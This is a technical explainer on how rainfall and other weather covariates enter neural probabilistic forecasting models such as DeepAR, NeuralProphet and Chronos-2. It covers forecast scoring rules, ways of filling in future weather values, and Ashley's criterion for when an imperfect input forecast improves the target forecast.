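# Exogenous covariates in neural probabilistic forecasting: when rainfall and weather inputs improve multi-step predictions

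## Weather inputs and multi-step probabilistic forecasts

Neural probabilistic forecasting uses neural networks to predict the future values of a time series and the uncertainty of those predictions. Many of these networks accept other series as extra inputs, and for rivers, groundwater and electricity demand these are mostly weather data. For example, *Experimental study of time series forecasting methods for groundwater level prediction* (Mbouopda, Guyet and colleagues, 2022) forecasts the water level in 1,026 French wells for each of the next 93 days. The inputs are three daily records for each well: its past levels, the rainfall at its site, and the evapotranspiration there, which is the water that returns to the air by evaporating from the soil and by passing through plants. The horizon is about three months because managers who want to anticipate a drought need roughly that much notice.

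The water level is the target, the series to forecast. Rainfall and evapotranspiration are covariates, or exogenous variables, which the model uses to help predict the target but does not itself predict. The forecast origin is the time when the forecast is made, and nothing after it is known for certain. The horizon is the number of steps the forecast covers, here 93. The lead time is the distance from the origin to a given step, so the value for day 30 has a lead time of 30 days. A forecast with origin $T$ and horizon $H$ covers the water levels $y_{T+1},\dots,y_{T+H}$.

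To test a model, researchers pick a past time as the forecast origin, withhold the target values after it, and compare the forecast with those values. A single origin tests a weather input on only one stretch of weather, which may have been unusually wet or dry. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) therefore move the origin forward up to 20 times per task in *fev-bench*, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, and average the results.

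A forecaster with a thousand wells can fit a separate local model to each well or one global model, with a single set of parameters, to all of them. The distinction concerns only training, so a global model can still forecast each well separately from that well's own history. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) notes that the same neural network can be either local or global without modification. The choice matters for weather inputs because six years of records from one well contain only six winters, which is little data for estimating how the water level responds to rain. A thousand wells provide many more pairs of rain and response, though from many different kinds of rock.

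### Quantiles, sample paths and the route to day 93

A point forecast gives one number per day. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution over the possible values,

$$p(y_{T+1},\dots,y_{T+H}\mid y_1,\dots,y_T,\,x),$$

where $x$ stands for the covariates. Some models output this as quantiles. The 0.9 quantile for day 30 is the level at or below which the water should stand with probability 0.9. Suppose the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles for that day are 10.1, 10.3 and 10.5 metres. The forecast then puts 80% probability on the range from 10.1 to 10.5 metres, with a median of 10.3.

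Other models output sample paths, typically a few hundred simulated 93-day trajectories, whose values on any day give that day's quantiles. Unlike separate daily quantiles, the paths also show how one day's error relates to the next, which is needed to estimate the chance that the level stays below a drought threshold for twenty consecutive days.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over many forecasts, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside the 80% intervals. Calibration alone is not hard to achieve. The range of levels in past years at the same date gives a roughly calibrated interval but provides a water manager with almost no new information, so a good forecast also has to be sharp, meaning that its intervals are narrow.

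Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe two basic strategies for multi-step forecasting. To forecast 93 days ahead with the recursive strategy, the forecaster trains a model to predict one day ahead and applies it 93 times, feeding each prediction back in as if it were a measurement. With the direct strategy, the forecaster trains a separate model for each lead time, so the model for day 30 predicts that day directly from the data available at the forecast origin. Many neural networks use a related strategy in which one network outputs all the lead times together.

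Errors in a recursive forecast can build up because the prediction for day 3 becomes an input for day 4, but the direct strategy is not better in general. The usual rule is that recursive forecasts have high bias and low variance, and direct forecasts the reverse. Green, Day and Abdallah (2025) show in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* that recursion can instead bring lower bias and higher variance in nonlinear models.

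For weather inputs the strategies differ in a more practical way. A recursive model that uses the previous day's rain needs the rain of day 1 in order to forecast day 2, and by the last step it needs 92 days of rain that has not fallen yet. A direct model can do without any of it. *Forecasting with regression*, a textbook section, gives the linear version:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=a_h+\sum_{j=1}^{k}b_{h,j}\,x_{j,T}.$$

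Here $x_{j,T}$ is the value of covariate $j$ at the origin, and the forecaster fits the constant $a_h$ and the weights $b_{h,j}$ to past pairs of covariates and levels that lie $h$ steps apart. Everything on the right-hand side is available at the origin.

### Past, future and static covariates

The model receives values of a past covariate only up to the forecast origin, and values of a future covariate for the forecast period as well. A static covariate is a fixed property of the series, such as well depth or rock type.

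*RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026), a neural network that forecasts river flow seven days ahead, uses all three kinds: 365 days of nine weather variables up to the origin, seven days of weather forecasts for six variables, and 84 fixed attributes of the catchment, the area of land that drains to the measuring point. Its inputs don't include measured river flow, so the network has to estimate how wet the catchment is from the weather record alone, and without weather it would have almost no basis for a forecast. In the well task, past levels already contain the effect of most past rain, so a rainfall input can improve the forecast only by adding information that those levels lack.

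Unlike weekdays, public holidays or a shop's planned promotions, future weather is not known in advance. A network that accepts future covariates will still run on any values a user supplies, and a study's results depend heavily on which values it used.

### Four ways to fill in the future weather

The most generous option is perfect foresight, in which the researcher gives the model the weather that actually occurred after the forecast origin. Forecasters call the result an ex post forecast, in contrast to an ex ante forecast, which uses only information available in advance. Perfect foresight is a legitimate way to test how well the model turns weather into water levels when the weather inputs are correct, provided that the model has not trained on the test period. Researchers sometimes take the future values from a reanalysis such as ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining a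 weather model with observations. That is also perfect foresight, apart from the errors in the reconstruction.

A researcher can instead use a real weather forecast, usually from numerical weather prediction (NWP), which computes the coming weather with physical models of the atmosphere. The test is fair only if a weather service had issued the forecasts by the forecast origin. Ozer and colleagues use seven-day forecasts in this way, and from 2016 onward their 365 days of past weather also consist of one-day-ahead forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF. Day-by-day weather forecasts lose most of their skill within about two weeks, so they could cover only the beginning of a 93-day horizon.

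Mbouopda and colleagues fill the 93 days with climatology, the average value for each calendar day in past years. They could have had the model predict rain and evapotranspiration recursively along with the level, but they judged that the accumulated errors would be worse. Averaging changes the pattern of rainfall, though. If 10 millimetres fell on 3 November in one year out of five and none in the other four, climatology puts 2 millimetres on that date. Over three months, this turns a few storms and many dry days into a long drizzle, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

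The last option is to use weather only as a past covariate, with no values after the forecast origin. This can still help where water moves slowly, because rain that fell three weeks ago may still be moving down to the water table and not yet show in the well.

Suppose a study reports that adding rainfall cuts the error of a 93-day forecast by 20%. The meaning of this figure depends on which weather inputs the researchers used after the forecast origin. Under perfect foresight, it combines the value of past rain with the value of knowing a season's weather in advance, and no water manager could achieve it. If the study used forecasts as issued at the time, an operator could have achieved the gain. If it used climatology, the future input contains nothing about this particular year, so the gain must come from rain before the origin or from a better account of the seasons. If it used no weather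 inputs after the origin, the gain comes from past rain.

*Forecasting with regression* explains that running one model with both real weather forecasts and perfect foresight separates the error due to poor covariate forecasts from the error due to a poor model. If the model treats the supplied weather as certain, its intervals leave out the uncertainty about the weather and will tend to be too narrow when the supplied weather is wrong.

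### Scores

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, in the units of the target:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1H\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}|y_t-\hat y_t|.$$

If the water level in a well is 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4 metres on three days and the forecasts were 10.1, 10.2 and 10.1 metres, the absolute errors are 0.1, 0 and 0.3 metres, and their mean, the MAE, is 0.13 metres.

An error of 0.13 metres is large for a well that barely moves and small for one that swings by several metres. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) corrects for this by dividing by the typical one-day change in the well's own history:

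$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac1H\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\frac1{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}.$$

In the example, the root mean squared error is 0.18 metres. If the root mean square of the level's past daily changes is 0.05 metres, the RMSSE is about 3.7. Over a long horizon, a value above 1 does not indicate failure, because the numerator includes errors made three months ahead while the denominator includes only one-day changes.

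Quantile forecasts need a score that treats the two directions of error differently. For a quantile level $q$ and forecast $\hat y^{(q)}$, the quantile loss is

$$L_q=\max\{q\,(y-\hat y^{(q)}),\ (1-q)(\hat y^{(q)}-y)\}.$$

If the 0.9 quantile forecast is 10.5 metres, the pinball loss is $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ for an outcome of 10.7 metres and $0.1\times0.2=0.02$ for an outcome of 10.3 metres. A forecast that is too low has nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, so a forecaster minimizes the average loss by choosing a level that the water exceeds one time in ten.

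The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to the whole distribution. In the form that appears in *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021), it is twice the quantile loss integrated over all levels:

$$\text{CRPS}=2\int_0^1 L_q\,dq.$$

In practice, researchers average the quantile loss over a grid of levels. For day 30, the three quantiles were 10.1, 10.3 and 10.5 metres. If the outcome is 10.4, the losses are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.01. Their mean is 0.03, and doubling it gives a CRPS estimate of 0.06 metres. A forecast that put all its probability on 10.3 would have scored 0.10, which is its absolute error. CRPS equals absolute error for any forecast that puts all its probability on one value, as *Bayesian Quantile-Based Correction and Synthesis of Hydrologic Products* (2026) notes, so CRPS and MAE are on the same scale, and lower is better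 for both. CRPS depends on both calibration and sharpness, but it scores each day separately, so it cannot detect sample paths with unrealistic dependence between days.

To compare models across many series, Shchur and colleagues scale the absolute error, or the quantile loss at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, by dividing it by the average absolute change from one season to the next in the series' history. Their quantile loss already includes the factor of 2. Their skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean, over tasks, of the model's error divided by the error of a baseline that repeats the last season. A model that halves the baseline's error on one task and equals it on another gets $1-\sqrt{0.5\times1}=0.29$.

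Hydrologists mostly report efficiencies, where 1 is perfect and there is no lower limit. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) compares the squared errors with those of always predicting the mean $\bar y$ of the observations:

$$\text{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_t(\hat y_t-y_t)^2}{\sum_t(y_t-\bar y)^2}.$$

A forecast with a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0 has the same squared error as always predicting the mean of the observed flows. For observed flows of 2, 4 and 9 cubic metres per second and forecasts of 3, 4 and 7, the squared errors sum to 5 and the squared deviations from the mean sum to 26, so the NSE is 1 − 5/26, or about 0.81.

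The Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) combines three separate comparisons:

$$\text{KGE}=1-\sqrt{(r-1)^2+(\alpha-1)^2+(\beta-1)^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between forecasts and observations, $\alpha$ the ratio of their standard deviations and $\beta$ the ratio of their means. (A modified version replaces $\alpha$ with the ratio of the coefficients of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.) The same three forecasts have a correlation of almost 1 and a mean only 7% too low, but their spread is just 58% of the observed one, and the KGE is 0.57. The two scores are not interchangeable, and zero does not mean the same thing on both. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, show that predicting the mean gives a KGE of $1-\sqrt2$, about −0.41, so a slightly negative KGE can still beat the mean.

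Forecasting better than the mean is easy for a river with strong seasons, and even easier for a well whose level changes little from day to day. It also matters whether a score covers one lead time or the whole horizon, because an average over 93 days can hide the benefit of a rainfall input that helps a good deal in the second week but not in the third month.

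## How DeepAR, NeuralProphet and newer models take in covariates

*DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) describes a recurrent neural network built at Amazon to forecast demand for large numbers of products at once. The network processes a series one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. DeepAR is a global model, so all products, or all wells in the groundwater case, share one set of weights.

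The state on day $t$ depends on the previous day's state, the previous day's target value and the covariates of day $t$ itself:

$$s_t=f(s_{t-1},\,y_{t-1},\,x_t).$$

The function $f$ is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common recurrent design with internal gates that control how much of the old state survives each step. The state then sets the parameters of a probability distribution for $y_t$. For a Gaussian distribution these are

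$$\mu_t=w_\mu^{\top}s_t+b_\mu,\qquad \sigma_t=\log\!\big(1+\exp(w_\sigma^{\top}s_t+b_\sigma)\big),$$

where the second formula keeps the standard deviation positive. Because $\sigma_t$ also depends on the state, the forecast can be wider after a storm than in a dry spell. For counts such as daily sales, Salinas and colleagues use a negative binomial distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\mu+\alpha\mu^2$. With a mean of 20 and $\alpha=0.5$ the variance is 220, against 20 for a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

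DeepAR divides each series' past values by one plus their average and multiplies its output by the same factor, so that large and small series can share weights. It rescales covariates to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a zero in the rain input means average rain, and a dry day has a negative value.

Training cuts the past into many overlapping windows and adjusts the weights to make the observed target values as probable as possible under the model. Every $y_{t-1}$ that enters the state is a real measurement. If the user trains on recorded rain, every $x_t$ is also a real measurement, so the network learns its response to rain as if rain forecasts were always exact.

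At forecast time, measurements are available only up to the origin $T$. The network runs through this history, computes $s_{T+1}$ from $s_T$, $y_T$ and $x_{T+1}$, and draws one random value from the resulting distribution. That value replaces the missing measurement in the next step, and repeating this to the end of the horizon produces one sample path. Salinas and colleagues drew 200 such paths per forecast.

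DeepAR trains on true past values and forecasts from its own samples. This mismatch can hurt models that generate text, but Salinas and colleagues saw no harm from it in their data. They also tried mixing the model's own samples into the training inputs, which slowed learning and did not clearly improve accuracy.

### Two days by hand

An LSTM is too large to run on paper, but a state made of a single number shows the mechanics. Take a well with its level in metres and rainfall $x_t$ in millimetres, and leave out the rescaling:

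$$s_t=0.5\,s_{t-1}+0.4\,(y_{t-1}-10)+0.01\,x_t,\qquad \mu_t=10+s_t,\qquad \sigma_t=\log(1+e^{s_t-3}).$$

At the origin the state is 0.2 and the level is 10.2 metres. The user supplies 10 millimetres of rain for day 1 and none for day 2.

The state on day 1 is $0.10+0.08+0.10=0.28$, so the forecast distribution has a mean of 10.28 metres and a standard deviation of 0.064. If the random draw is 10.35, the state on day 2 is $0.5\times0.28+0.4\times0.35+0=0.28$ and the mean is again 10.28. If the second draw is 10.31, the first path is 10.35, 10.31.

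For the next path, the network starts again from the origin. If the draw for day 1 is now 10.20, the state on day 2 is $0.14+0.08=0.22$ and the mean falls to 10.22. A low draw on day 1 lowers the mean for day 2, which gives the paths realistic dependence between days. With 200 paths, the 0.9 quantile for day 2 is roughly the value that 20 of them exceed.

Suppose the user had supplied no rain for day 1. The state would have been 0.18 and the mean 10.18, which is 0.10 metres lower. If each draw equals its mean, the mean for day 2 is 0.09 metres lower, even though that day's rain is unchanged. The gap shrinks by a tenth each day and is still about 0.01 metres on day 20. An error in one day's rain affects the forecast for every later day, through both the state and the level that the network feeds back to itself.

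In this toy model, rain changes the mean immediately and the effect then fades. A real LSTM has dozens of numbers in its state and can retain information about a storm for weeks before it affects the mean. This delayed response is closer to the behavior of many wells.

The equation for $s_{T+1}$ contains $x_{T+1}$, so DeepAR needs a rainfall value for the day after the origin to produce even its first forecast, and 93 values for a 93-day horizon. The equation has no way to mark a value as unknown, and setting the missing rescaled values to zero amounts to assuming average rain on those days. All the sample paths use the same supplied rainfall, so their spread does not include uncertainty about the weather.

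Salinas and colleagues assume that covariates are "known for all time points" and give price and promotions as examples. Their experiments used the age of each series, calendar variables such as the day of the week, and a product category or series identity, all of which are known in advance. DeepAR's design suits such covariates well, but the paper did not test it with rainfall.

### NeuralProphet's six parts

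Triebe, Hewamalage and colleagues (2021), in *NeuralProphet*, took a different starting point, Facebook's forecasting tool Prophet, which splits a series into a trend, seasons and holidays so that an analyst can inspect each part. Prophet does not use the latest values of the series. NeuralProphet adds them, along with covariates, and the forecast is a sum:

$$\hat y_t=G(t)+S(t)+E(t)+F(t)+A(t)+L(t).$$

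- $G$ is the trend, a line whose slope may change at a limited number of dates.
- $S$ is the seasonality, a sum of sine and cosine waves with yearly, weekly or daily periods.
- $E$ adds a fixed effect for each event or holiday.
- $F$ holds the future regressors, NeuralProphet's name for future covariates.
- $A$ is the autoregression, the part that depends on past values of the target.
- $L$ holds the lagged regressors, which are past covariates.

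Only the trend and the seasonality are active by default, so a user has to switch on everything that concerns weather or recent levels.

A lagged regressor works like the direct strategy. From the last $p$ values of rain, a small module produces the rain effect for all the lead times together. In its default linear form the effect at lead time $k$ is

$$L_{T+k}=\sum_{j=0}^{p-1}w_{k,j}\,x_{T-j},$$

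with a separate weight for each pair of lag and lead time. Suppose it rained 10 millimetres on the day of the origin and 20 the day before, and the two weights for day 20 are 0.002 and 0.003 metres per millimetre. The rain effect on day 20 is then $0.02+0.06=0.08$ metres. Nothing on the right-hand side lies after the origin. Thirty days of rain and a 93-day horizon already require 2,790 weights, which is a lot to estimate from one well, and Triebe and colleagues offer a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The autoregression has the same form, with past levels in place of past rain.

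The default future regressor is much simpler. It multiplies the covariate by one coefficient on the same day:

$$F_{T+k}=d\,x_{T+k}.$$

Here the regressor's value for day $T+k$ has to exist before the forecast can run, and NeuralProphet's documentation requires future regressors for the whole horizon. With $d=0.01$, 10 millimetres of rain on day 1 raises the forecast for day 1 by 0.10 metres but doesn't change the forecast for day 2, because the autoregression's inputs stop at the forecast origin. In the DeepAR example, the same rain still added 0.09 metres on day 2.

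To model a delayed response, a user has to add copies of the rain series shifted by one day, two days and so on, each as its own future regressor. In a copy shifted by 20 days, the values for the first 20 days of the horizon are already known because that rain has fallen. The library can also replace the coefficient with a small neural network, or multiply a regressor's effect by the trend.

NeuralProphet forecasts all lead times at once, so as the forecast origin moves forward, each date gets several forecasts made at different times. The library stores each lead time in its own column. The third column, for example, holds the forecasts made three steps earlier. An analyst can then measure whether rain improves forecasts at some lead times but not others.

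### Quantile columns and sample paths

NeuralProphet gives a single value per day unless the user asks for quantiles. For a 90% interval, the user requests the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, and the library fits them with the quantile loss, as NeuralProphet's *Uncertainty Quantification* explains. The output is one number per quantile and day, so unlike DeepAR's paths, it doesn't show how values on different days depend on each other.

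Salinas and colleagues tested how much the dependence between time steps matters by shuffling DeepAR's sampled values separately at each step. This removes the dependence but leaves each step's distribution unchanged. Single-step forecasts did not change, but for totals over nine steps, calibration got worse and the 0.9 quantile loss rose by 10%.

NeuralProphet's quantiles come with no guarantee of coverage on new data. The library therefore offers conformal prediction, which widens the forecast by a margin estimated from a held-out calibration period. The simplest version takes a chosen percentile of the absolute errors from that period, say the 90th, and extends every forecast by that amount in both directions. In the documentation's example, which forecasts the hourly electricity load of a San Francisco hospital, the margin was 161 for a model without past loads and 20 for one that used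 the last three days of loads. The loads were often between 800 and 1,100. If calibration uses observed weather and the operational forecast does not, the margin will be too small.

### What the libraries accept

A study that reports results for "DeepAR with rainfall" used some particular implementation, and the implementations differ in ways that change the experiment.

Amazon's commercial version of DeepAR mostly follows the original paper. AWS's *Use the SageMaker AI DeepAR forecasting algorithm* requires each covariate series to be as long as the target history plus the forecast horizon, with no gaps, though the target may have them. Unlike the paper's model, Amazon's version also gives the network older target values automatically, according to AWS's *How the DeepAR Algorithm Works*. For hourly data, these include values from about one, two and three days earlier, so the network receives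 part of any seasonal weather pattern through the target.

The documentation for NeuralForecast, an open-source library maintained by the company Nixtla, is inconsistent about whether its DeepAR model accepts past-only covariates. The overview table lists only future and static covariates, and one version of the *DeepAR* page states that "historic exogenous variables are not available for the model", although the function still has an argument for them. Another version of the page describes past-only covariates that shape the state up to the forecast origin and that the library masks afterwards, and calls this an extension of the paper's formulation. It's not clear which version is newer. A study that used this library should report its version number, because the same script could fail on one version and run on another.

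The table in the same documentation shows that covariate support varies across other networks. NHITS, TFT, TiDE and the library's LSTM accept past, future and static covariates. Informer and TimeXer accept only future covariates. PatchTST, NLinear and the original N-BEATS accept none. Running TFT with and without rain shows how much the rain contributes, whereas comparing TFT with rain against PatchTST without it also changes the architecture.

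Gaps in the weather record are a smaller problem. NeuralProphet fills short gaps by linear interpolation, which is harmless for temperature but creates a false wet spell in rainfall data. For example, if three days are missing between a day with 12 mm of rain and a dry day, it fills them in with 9, 6 and 3 mm.

### Filling the horizon when only past rain exists

A user whose DeepAR accepts no past covariates has several ways around the restriction, apart from switching to a network that does accept them.

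One option is to shift the rain series by the whole horizon and label it a future covariate. With $H=93$, the input for day $t$ is the rain of day $t-93$. The last day of the horizon uses the rain of day $T$, so every value is known. The early lead times lose the most information. When the network forecasts day 1, the latest rain it has received fell on day $T-92$, and the next 92 days are missing except as far as past water levels reflect them. With a seven-day horizon, only six days are missing. The long shift may lose very little for a well that responds to rain after about three months, but for a river it would discard nearly all the useful rain data.

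Another option is to forecast the rain separately and use the result as the covariate. At most sites, more than half of all days are dry, so the median forecast for a distant day is zero, and using the median for each of 93 days gives the model three months without rain. Using the mean gives it light rain every day, as climatology does. Simulated rain paths contain storms and dry spells of realistic size, though on the wrong dates. A user can pair each rain path with one DeepAR sample path, so that uncertainty about the rain widens the forecast of the level. This takes more programming than a single run with one rain series, which is probably why the simpler version is common.

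Mbouopda and colleagues chose climatology, which needs no weather model, but its smooth seasonal curve does not match the real storms in the training data. Giving DeepAR the curve in training as well as forecasting removes this mismatch, but the model then no longer receives past storms as inputs unless the library accepts them separately.

A last idea, from the Amazon user forum thread *Setting up data for DeepAR targets and categories for simultaneous data*, is to treat each unknown series as another target. The person who answered was not optimistic, and the state equation shows why. A well's state receives only that well's own past levels and covariates, so if rain is a separate target, the two series share weights but no rain value enters the well's state.

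### Pretrained models that take covariates directly

DeepAR and NeuralProphet learn during training how a target responds to rain. A time-series foundation model forecasts a new well with its existing weights, so it must infer the response from the history supplied with the request, which is called in-context learning. For several years, most of these foundation models could not take covariates.

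Amazon's Chronos-2 gives the target and each covariate its own row of numbers, running from the start of the history to the end of the forecast horizon (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025, *Chronos-2*). A future covariate has values throughout, while the target and any past covariates are blank after the forecast origin. The model first standardizes each row using its historical mean and standard deviation, then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large values. If rain averages 2 millimetres a day with a standard deviation of 5, a 40-millimetre storm becomes 2.7 and an 80-millimetre storm becomes 3.4, so the heaviest storms end up close together.

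Chronos-2 then replaces the blanks with zeros. On this scale zero stands for 2 millimetres of rain, so a missing value looks like a real reading, as in DeepAR. But Chronos-2 also receives a mask, a second row with a 1 where a value is real and a 0 where it is missing. The network can therefore tell average rain from unknown rain, and one set of weights handles past covariates, future covariates and records with gaps.

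The program cuts each row into patches, blocks of consecutive days, and the network processes them with alternating layers of time attention and group attention. Attention is a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the data. Time attention combines patches within one row. Group attention combines rows at the same patch, so the patch of levels for early March can draw on the rain of early March. A delayed response needs both, because group attention brings January's rain into the January patch of the level row and time attention carries it from there to March. The network outputs 21 quantiles for every day of the horizon in a single pass. Like NeuralProphet's quantiles, these describe each day separately.

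For tasks with covariates, Ansari and colleagues trained their model entirely on synthetic data, generating random series and linking them either at the same time step or with delays. In the extended paper, *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) explain that some of the delayed links come from recurrent networks with random weights, which produce responses that depend on a long stretch of history, as groundwater's do. The model accepts up to 8,192 past steps, or about 22 years of daily data, but a well with only three years of records still provides few wet winters to estimate from, even with a pretrained model.

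Google's TimesFM was univariate until its 2.5 release in September 2025. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, describe its successor, which also alternates attention over time with attention across series. Its time attention lets a patch draw on earlier patches in its own row but not on later ones. To make known future values available at earlier patches, the model joins each patch of a future covariate with the patches that follow it. Over the horizon, it masks the target and past covariates but leaves future covariates visible, then fills in all the masked patches together. *$t_0$* (2026) describes another model with attention across the target and both past and future covariates. The much smaller model in *CITRAS-FM* (2026) uses a shifted form of attention to bring covariate values from the horizon into the forecast.

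Ansari and colleagues (2025) compared what the main pretrained models could take in as of October 2025. The table adds TimesFM-3, from August 2026.

| Pretrained model | Past covariates | Future covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, COSMIC, Moirai-1.0 | yes | yes |
| Toto-1.0 | yes | no |
| TabPFN-TS | no | yes |
| TimesFM-2.5, TiRex, Chronos-Bolt, Moirai-2.0, Sundial | no | no |
| TimesFM-3 | yes | yes |

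A "yes" in such a table means only that the model accepts the input. Dange and Sarawagi (2025), in *TFMAdapter*, gave Moirai the true future values of the target as a covariate. Moirai could have forecast perfectly by copying them, but it still made errors. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) lists Moirai among the models that use covariates only after further training. The same copying test would be an easy check for anyone about to rely on a model's weather inputs.

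### A regression beside the model

A univariate foundation model can still benefit from weather if a separate regression handles the covariates. The regression is usually ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. For one covariate, with both series measured from their averages, the coefficient is

$$b=\frac{\sum_t x_t\,y_t}{\sum_t x_t^2+\lambda}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ pulls $b$ towards zero, which protects against chance correlations in a short history.

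In a four-day example, rainfall is 0, 0, 0 and 8 millimetres and levels are 10.0, 10.1, 10.0 and 10.3 metres. The averages are 2 millimetres and 10.1 metres. The products of the rain and level deviations sum to 1.6 and the squared rain deviations sum to 48, so without a penalty $b$ would be 0.033 metres per millimetre. With $\lambda=16$ it is 0.025. Subtracting the average level and the rain effect leaves residuals of −0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.05 metres, and the foundation model receives only these residuals. If it continues the pattern, it forecasts −0.05 metres for day 5. With a weather forecast of 4 millimetres of rain for that day, the regression would add $10.1+0.025\times2=10.15$ metres, and the final forecast would be 10.10 metres.

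For TimesFM 2.5, the usage notes in OpenSkillIndex's *Agent-skills-hub timesfm-forecasting* list two modes, "xreg + timesfm" and "timesfm + xreg". The first is the order just shown. In the second, the foundation model forecasts the target from the target's past values, and the regression then predicts that forecast's errors from the covariates. If past levels already account for most of the rain's effect, the errors depend little on rain and its coefficient is small.

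This approach assumes a linear response to rain, which occurs on the same day unless the user adds shifted copies of the rain series, as with NeuralProphet. For every copy whose shift is shorter than the lead time, the regression needs rainfall values from the forecast horizon. In the simplest version, the regression also moves every quantile by the same amount, so the forecast interval does not reflect the uncertainty in $b$, whether it is estimated from four days or four hundred.

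Jing, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting with Factor-Augmented Time Series Foundation Models*, apply the same idea to supply-chain data. Their extra inputs are trends and seasonal patterns that a statistical model extracts from many related series. They consider both passing these to the foundation model as covariates and removing them first so that the model forecasts what remains.

### Small adapters

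An adapter is a small trainable module attached to a pretrained model whose own weights stay fixed. *ChronosX* (Pineda Arango, Mercado and colleagues, 2025) adds two adapters to the original Chronos, which took no covariates. One uses past covariates to adjust the model's internal representation of the history, and the other uses future covariates to adjust the output distribution. Users train both on their own dataset, so they need training data from wells like the ones they want to forecast.

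*LightGTS-Cov* (Shang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) brings in covariates only after the pretrained model has produced its internal forecast. A small network of about 100,000 weights combines that forecast with the past covariates, and a second step adds the future covariates for the matching part of the horizon. The result is a correction that the model adds to its original forecast. If the weather is uninformative, training can push this correction towards zero. The model is trained on mean squared error, so it produces a point forecast.

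Dange and Sarawagi fit their adapter only to the history in a single request, without training on other series. Fitting it requires the forecasts the foundation model would have made for each past day, which would take far too many runs. They therefore run the model on only three past windows, those with the lowest, middle and highest average values, and fit a simple regression to approximate its forecasts for all the other days. A Gaussian process, a regression method that predicts a new case from similar earlier ones, then learns how the true values depend on these approximate forecasts and the covariates together. To make the final forecast, it uses the future covariates, which the user again has to supply.

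*Tafsut* (2026) extends the idea to one adapter for any model. The adapter takes in another model's forecast quantiles, the target's history and the covariates, and outputs corrected quantiles. The researchers trained it on the forecasts of a single model and then used the same weights with seven. Such an adapter could improve a forecast by correcting the other model's habitual errors, without using the weather covariates. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran it twice on the same forecasts, once with the covariates and once with them masked.

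## What theory predicts about forecast inputs

Users often train a network on recorded weather and then run it on forecast weather, which is less accurate. Econometricians faced the same problem long before neural networks. A model that explains crop prices by income and harvests needs forecasts of both to predict next year's price. In *On the Usefulness of Macroeconomic Forecasts as Inputs to Forecasting Models* (1983), Richard Ashley worked out how inaccurate an input forecast can be before the model does better without it. His argument applies equally to rainfall.

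### Ashley's criterion

Suppose the target depends on one covariate,

$$y=b\,x+\varepsilon,$$

with both series measured from their averages. The covariate has variance $V$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Assume for now that the forecaster has learned $b$ exactly from recorded weather. At forecast time the true $x$ is missing, so the forecaster supplies $\hat x=x+u$, where $u$ is the error of the weather forecast and $m$ is its mean square.

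The target forecast is then $b\hat x$, and it misses by $\varepsilon-bu$. A forecaster who leaves the covariate out predicts the average and misses by $\varepsilon+bx$. If the noise has no correlation with the weather or with the weather forecast's errors, the two mean squared errors are

$$\text{with the forecast: }\sigma^2+b^2m,\qquad \text{without it: }\sigma^2+b^2V.$$

The forecast covariate therefore helps only if $m<V$. The slope and the noise affect how much it helps or harms, but not whether it helps.

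With a covariate variance of 100, a slope of 0.5 and a noise variance of 9, the numbers are as follows.

| Covariate supplied | Its mean squared error | Error variance of the target |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 9 |
| Fair forecast | 40 | 19 |
| Average value, or no covariate | 100 | 34 |
| Poor forecast | 150 | 46.5 |

Supplying a covariate's average value every day is the same as leaving it out. The climatology that Mbouopda and colleagues used for their wells would therefore neither improve nor worsen the forecasts of a linear model that already includes the seasons.

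A weather forecast can have a larger error than the climatological average. If a forecast has the same mean and variance $V$ as the real weather and correlation $\rho$ with it, its mean squared error is $2V(1-\rho)$, which is below $V$ only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. With $V = 100$ and zero correlation, the mean squared error is 200 and the target's error variance is 59. A single run of a weather model behaves roughly like this at long lead times, because it keeps simulating storms of realistic size on the wrong days. The average of many runs flattens towards climatology, so its error levels off near $V$.

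In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) analyze this second kind of forecast. They call a forecast rational if its errors are uncorrelated with the forecast, and show that the mean squared error of a rational forecast equals the variance of the outcome minus the variance of the forecast. This error can never exceed $V$, so a rational weather forecast cannot fail Ashley's test.

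A forecast that passes can still do harm. Allen (1984), in *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models*, reports that Ashley's own trials left room for doubt whenever the ratio $m/V$ was above about 0.7. One likely reason is that a real forecaster has to estimate the slope. If the estimate has standard error $s$, and the weather forecast's errors are independent of the weather, the target's error variance grows by $s^2(V+m)$. Writing $t$ for $b/s$, the condition becomes

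$$\frac{m}{V}<\frac{t^2-1}{t^2+1}.$$

The limit is 0.6 when the slope is twice its standard error, 0.7 when it is about 2.4 times, and 0.8 when it is three times.

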